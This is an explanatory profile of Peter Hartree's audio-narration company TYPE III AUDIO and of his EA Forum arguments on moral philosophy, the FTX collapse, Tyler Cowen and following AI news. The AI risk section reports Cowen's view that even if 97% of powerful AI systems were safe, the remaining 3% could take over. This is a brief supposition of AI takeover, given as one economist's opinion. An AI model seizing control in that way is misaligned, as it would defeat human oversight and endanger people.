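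TYPE III AUDIO continued its AI service. In April 2025, it said it narrated most articles on the 80,000 Hours website, and new episodes were still appearing in the EA Forum's larger feed that October. By March 2026, the 80,000 Hours narration feed had 243 episodes. The AI readings are credited to TYPE III AUDIO, and authors or other people read some of the rest.

In late August 2026, TYPE III AUDIO's home page also listed feeds for Redwood Research, which works on AI safety; Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI; and Sentinel, whose forecasters publish a weekly roundup of global risks. Four of the feeds had new episodes that month: LessWrong, Redwood Research, Sentinel and *ChinAI*. In mid-November, LessWrong's podcast still credited the company with new narrations.

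LessWrong's podcast of popular posts had 740 episodes by early 2026 and was adding one about every two days, according to My Podcast Data's *LessWrong (Curated & Popular)*. The total includes episodes from before TYPE III AUDIO existed. There are no published figures for the company's audience, revenue or staff after its first year, so it is unclear whether it still depends on grants.

The home page also has three warm testimonials, from Phadke, Arden Koehler of 80,000 Hours, and Richard Chappell, who co-edits an online textbook on utilitarianism. They are marketing, and all date from the company's first year. LessWrong and 80,000 Hours were both clients in 2022 and were still using the service in 2026, which is better evidence of satisfaction.

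## What has he argued about effective altruism and AI risk?

Hartree joined the EA Forum in December 2014 and has written about 260 comments there. He mainly argues that moral philosophy is worth acting on, but that people who try should keep to ordinary moral rules because it is easy to do badly. He is more confident about preventing catastrophes, because nearly every reasonable moral view supports it. He has said much less about AI, and most of that is about how people keep up with the news.

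Most posts by peterhartree since August 2022 either announce audio or share someone else's ideas. Several from the autumn and winter of 2022–23 presented criticism of effective altruism or the philosophy behind it. He didn't necessarily agree with everything he shared, and his own opinions are mostly in the comments.

### Bernard Williams and impartiality

Effective altruism relies heavily on impartiality, the idea that everyone's interests count equally, however distant they are from the person deciding. The British philosopher Bernard Williams was one of the best-known critics of this idea. Hartree introduced Williams's views on 7 September 2022, in a post that scored only 4 points in readers' votes.

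In Hartree's later summary, Williams thought moral philosophy was about making sense of the situation people find themselves in and deciding what to do about it. Williams objected to philosophers who believe a description of the world has more authority the less it depends on anyone's point of view.

Hartree thought the post was underrated and recommended it himself, apparently in a thread he started on 1 January 2023 to collect neglected posts. He wrote that Williams was a divisive figure, especially in Oxford, but that Derek Parfit had been right to take him seriously. Parfit, an Oxford philosopher whose work on future generations strongly influenced effective altruism, saw Williams as his most important antagonist. Hartree thinks Williams is worth reading but does not adopt all of Williams's conclusions.

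One reader replied that they had never worked out how differences between plausible theories of what morality is could affect a decision. Hartree argued in December 2022 that where moral intuitions come from affects how far people should trust them, which partly answers the reader's question.

### Fervent believers and 51:49 bets

After FTX collapsed, Hartree shared an analysis by Samo Burja on 17 November 2022 of what the collapse meant for effective altruism. On 3 December he posted a podcast extract, *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*, in which Patel, the host, and Hobart, a finance writer, discussed why the movement had produced someone like Sam Bankman-Fried.

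Hobart argued that many societies have put their most fervent believers somewhere, such as a monastery, where they can't do much damage to others. Effective altruism has no such place, and its most committed members also tend to have skills that can make them rich, and therefore powerful. Hobart suggested that they work as advisers in other organisations and leave the final decisions to someone less fervent, though he thought some fanaticism was better than none.

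Patel joked about people who would wager civilisation on "51:49 schemes". The numbers come from an interview in which the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried said he would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so someone who cares only about the average outcome should always play again. But the chance that anything survives ten rounds is about 1 in 840 (0.51¹⁰).

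### The exchange with Richard Chappell

Hartree set out his own position later that month, in an argument with the philosopher Richard Chappell. The journalist Dylan Matthews had written in Vox that effective altruism gave philosophers too much influence and that this had helped Bankman-Fried go wrong. Chappell (2022), in *Reflections on Vox's "How effective altruism let SBF happen"*, agreed that the movement needed more respect for good governance, but he didn't blame philosophy and thought the lesson was to be wary of powerful people in general, not powerful philosophers in particular.

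On 13 December Hartree replied by imagining a choice between two kings. Both are 30 and immature, but one has spent the past ten years in a bubble of philosophy that judges actions by their consequences. Hartree said he would choose the other if he knew nothing else about them. He admitted this was a caricature, and said evidence of practical wisdom could change his mind.

Chappell answered that Matthews had given no evidence of philosophers blurring the line between thought experiments and real decisions. Matthews himself accepted that most of the movement's funding decisions were well grounded. Chappell also argued that Bankman-Fried had not followed his theory successfully, since his choices didn't maximise happiness, and that he lacked prudence.

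In his longest reply, on 14 December, Hartree wrote that using philosophers' ideas to inform real decisions is central to effective altruism, and that he was very glad people were attempting it. But he thought even the wisest humans were unqualified for the job. He called many of the attempts "51:49 bets at best", which were sometimes worth making, but rarely without a grave downside, and never without an obligation to listen carefully to feedback from the world. He thought people with a taste for tidy systems often underrate how messy it is to turn an abstract idea into a decision, and how much deference to existing customs this involves, and so make bad decisions on principle.

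He also thought that people in effective altruism shouldn't exempt themselves from common moral rules. Chappell had quoted John Stuart Mill, who wrote that inherited moral beliefs are the rules for ordinary people, and for the philosopher too "until he has succeeded in finding better". Hartree worried that people may be too quick to count themselves as philosophers who have found something better. He wrote that wise philosophers of genius are extremely rare, and he didn't include even Parfit among them. Chappell replied that he agreed about exemptions. He took Mill to mean that everyone should revise a norm once there are good grounds to, as with older condemnations of homosexuality.

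Hartree thought Bankman-Fried had hedged so badly that he might have been criminally negligent. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023, so Hartree's judgment was too mild. The verdict supports his point about common rules more than his point about bets, because taking customers' money would have been wrong even at much better odds.

### Why catastrophes are different

Hartree thought people are mostly clueless about what philosophy implies in practice, but he made an exception for catastrophes. He argued that they are bad according to common sense and nearly all reasonable moral theories, apart from, notably, negative utilitarianism, which aims only to reduce suffering. He thought the world was doing too little to prevent them, and that effective altruism, among other groups, should push for sensible measures to reduce the risk and prepare for disasters.

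He was much less sure of Parfit's claim that extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills 99.9% of people. Parfit's reason was that extinction also prevents all future generations. Hartree put some of his confidence in this view, but not most of it. Someone who accepts Parfit's claim will concentrate on the few risks that could kill everyone, while someone who doubts it has almost as much reason to worry about a terrible pandemic that leaves survivors.

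Chappell saw no special risk in letting philosophy inform decisions. He argued that real-world decisions are risky with or without it, and that the world had started to take existential risk at all seriously only after philosophers drew attention to it. He suspected that he and Hartree agreed about which actions were bad and disagreed only about whether philosophy supports them.

Hartree strongly disagreed about the risk. He argued that norms that have survived long cultural and biological selection usually beat individuals' explicit reasoning. He believed that Enlightenment philosophers had often assumed the opposite, and that their mistake was plausibly a necessary condition for some horrific violence since. He also gave philosophers only part of the credit for putting catastrophic risk on the agenda. He said economists and astronomers had helped, and that the anti-nuclear and environmental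 movements may have done more than effective altruism had so far.

Chappell had the stronger argument on whether thought experiments were distorting the movement's decisions. When Chappell asked for evidence, Hartree said he was short of time and that most readers could probably find some themselves, and he suggested a call instead.

Hartree's point about selection is a reason for caution even without examples, but norms can also survive because they suit powerful people or because nobody has challenged them. He recognised another limit himself, which is that learning by trial and error seems unlikely to go well with modern technology. That helps to explain why he treats catastrophes differently, since nobody can learn from extinction. But it also means people have to rely more on careful reasoning about things that have never happened, which philosophers are used to doing.

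Hartree still seems to stand by the long comment. It appears first on his forum profile, above comments from 2024, probably because he pinned it.

### Tyler Cowen and separate buckets

Cowen gave an online talk on effective altruism on 15 December 2022, the day after that exchange, according to *The Philosophy of Effective Altruism* (2022), an event page from CEPPA, a centre at the University of St Andrews. Hartree published a transcript of the talk on 13 January 2023.

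Cowen strongly favoured effective altruism overall, partly because it attracted more talented young people than anything else he knew of. He thought nearly everyone is far too partial to their own group, so effective altruists are right to push in the other direction. But he didn't think anyone could be completely impartial. If aliens invaded, he said, virtually everyone would fight for humanity without first calculating whether the aliens would create more happiness on Earth.

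*Tyler Cowen on effective altruism (December 2022)* also includes Cowen's answer to Parfit's "repugnant conclusion". If the value of a population is the sum of the value of its lives, a large enough number of people with lives barely worth living is better than 200 billion people with superb lives. Cowen replied that lives this different are like the lives of two species, and that no single unit of wellbeing can measure both.

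In *Tyler on effective altruism (December 2022)*, Hartree summarized Cowen's talk in six points for Twitter. They include Cowen's doubts about philosophy and measurement, his warning that the movement would by default blend into the US Democratic Party, and his view that many effective altruists could learn more from religion. Hartree himself added at the end that some people, especially in Oxford effective altruism circles, dismiss Cowen's later work because of how he communicates. In the exchange with Chappell, Hartree had called Cowen perhaps one of the great philosophers, and certainly better than Parfit.

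He has more explicitly adopted Cowen's doubt that everything valuable can be measured on a single scale. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, explained the practical problem in an interview that appears in a comment under *Byrne Hobart and Dwarkesh Patel on hardcore believers*. If a chicken counts for 1% as much as a person, campaigns for farm animals may do so much good that a donor should fund nothing else, but if it counts for a millionth as much, the donor should ignore farm animals completely. Karnofsky didn't know the right number, so Open Philanthropy divided its money into buckets and applied a different moral outlook to each.

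Hartree had linked to Karnofsky's writing on this approach during the exchange with Chappell, and he defended it in forum comments from around early 2024. He rejected the demand to compare value across buckets. He also wanted to allow for duties that may not depend on consequences, such as a duty to put members of one's own community first, and to avoid switching causes whenever a best guess changes. He accepted that this was a messy collection of reasons, but as someone drawn to philosophical pragmatism, he thought it could be good enough.

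The approach keeps a donor from relying entirely on one theory, but it doesn't determine how much money each bucket should get. Someone still has to weigh chickens against people, at least roughly, to set the budget.

### AI risk

Cowen spent much of his talk on existential risk and AI, but Hartree left both out of his six points. Cowen considered nuclear war a bigger danger than AI. He wanted the United States to go "full steam ahead" on AI so that China wouldn't get there first, and suspected that people working on AI alignment had so far made AI riskier. He also doubted alignment would work, because even if 97% of powerful systems were safe, the other 3% could take over.

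Publishing the transcript does not show that Hartree shares these opinions. Three weeks earlier, on 23 December 2022, he had shared *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the AI researcher Katja Grace that takes nearly the opposite position. In March 2023 he also wrote a thread restating some economists' case for worrying less about AI. He was trying to present their best argument, not his own view.

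On 28 September 2024, Hartree asked forum users how they followed news about AI and AI safety. In comments that appear to come from that discussion, peterhartree argued that a surprisingly big problem is that people don't know "important simple facts". Over the years he had often expected someone to know something important and found they didn't. He thought many people, including very influential ones, could fix this efficiently if they made it a priority and had a plan. He wanted to work out what particular figures in AI safety should do, and how he could make it happen. As a very small first step, he had encouraged the forecaster Peter Wildeford to share his Twitter lists on AI technology and policy again.

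Hartree had made a similar complaint about Cowen. He had told more than five people, who he thought should already have known, that Cowen is the only person to have written a paper with Parfit. Examples like these make the problem plausible, but they don't show how common it is among people who make decisions about AI, or whether better-informed people would decide differently. Hartree also had a business interest in one of the remedies, since his company turns newsletters into podcasts.

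His description of his own habits is useful evidence, though. He checked a few sources most afternoons or evenings, blocked most of them in the morning, and saved longer pieces to a reading list, of which he read about a fifth. He rarely missed a big story, but thought he missed several things each week that he would really have liked to know. He subscribed to far too many newsletters and didn't reliably read even those he considered fairly essential. He had also never sat down to ask why he followed AI news. If someone this interested in how to keep up with AI news still struggles to do it, more lists and newsletters will probably help less than choosing a few and dropping the rest.

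In 2025, commenting on the pace of AI progress, he wrote that things had felt very different to him since OpenAI released its o3 model in April and, for coding, since Anthropic released its Claude 4 models in May. He pointed out that Anthropic's annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion in January to $5 billion in August. Around the same time, he pressed another forum user on exactly which groups of start-ups the head of Y Combinator had said were growing faster than any before them because of generative AI.

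These comments are about what AI can do and how fast companies are growing, not about how dangerous AI is. Hartree doesn't seem to have published an estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, or to have commented publicly on AI risk in 2026.
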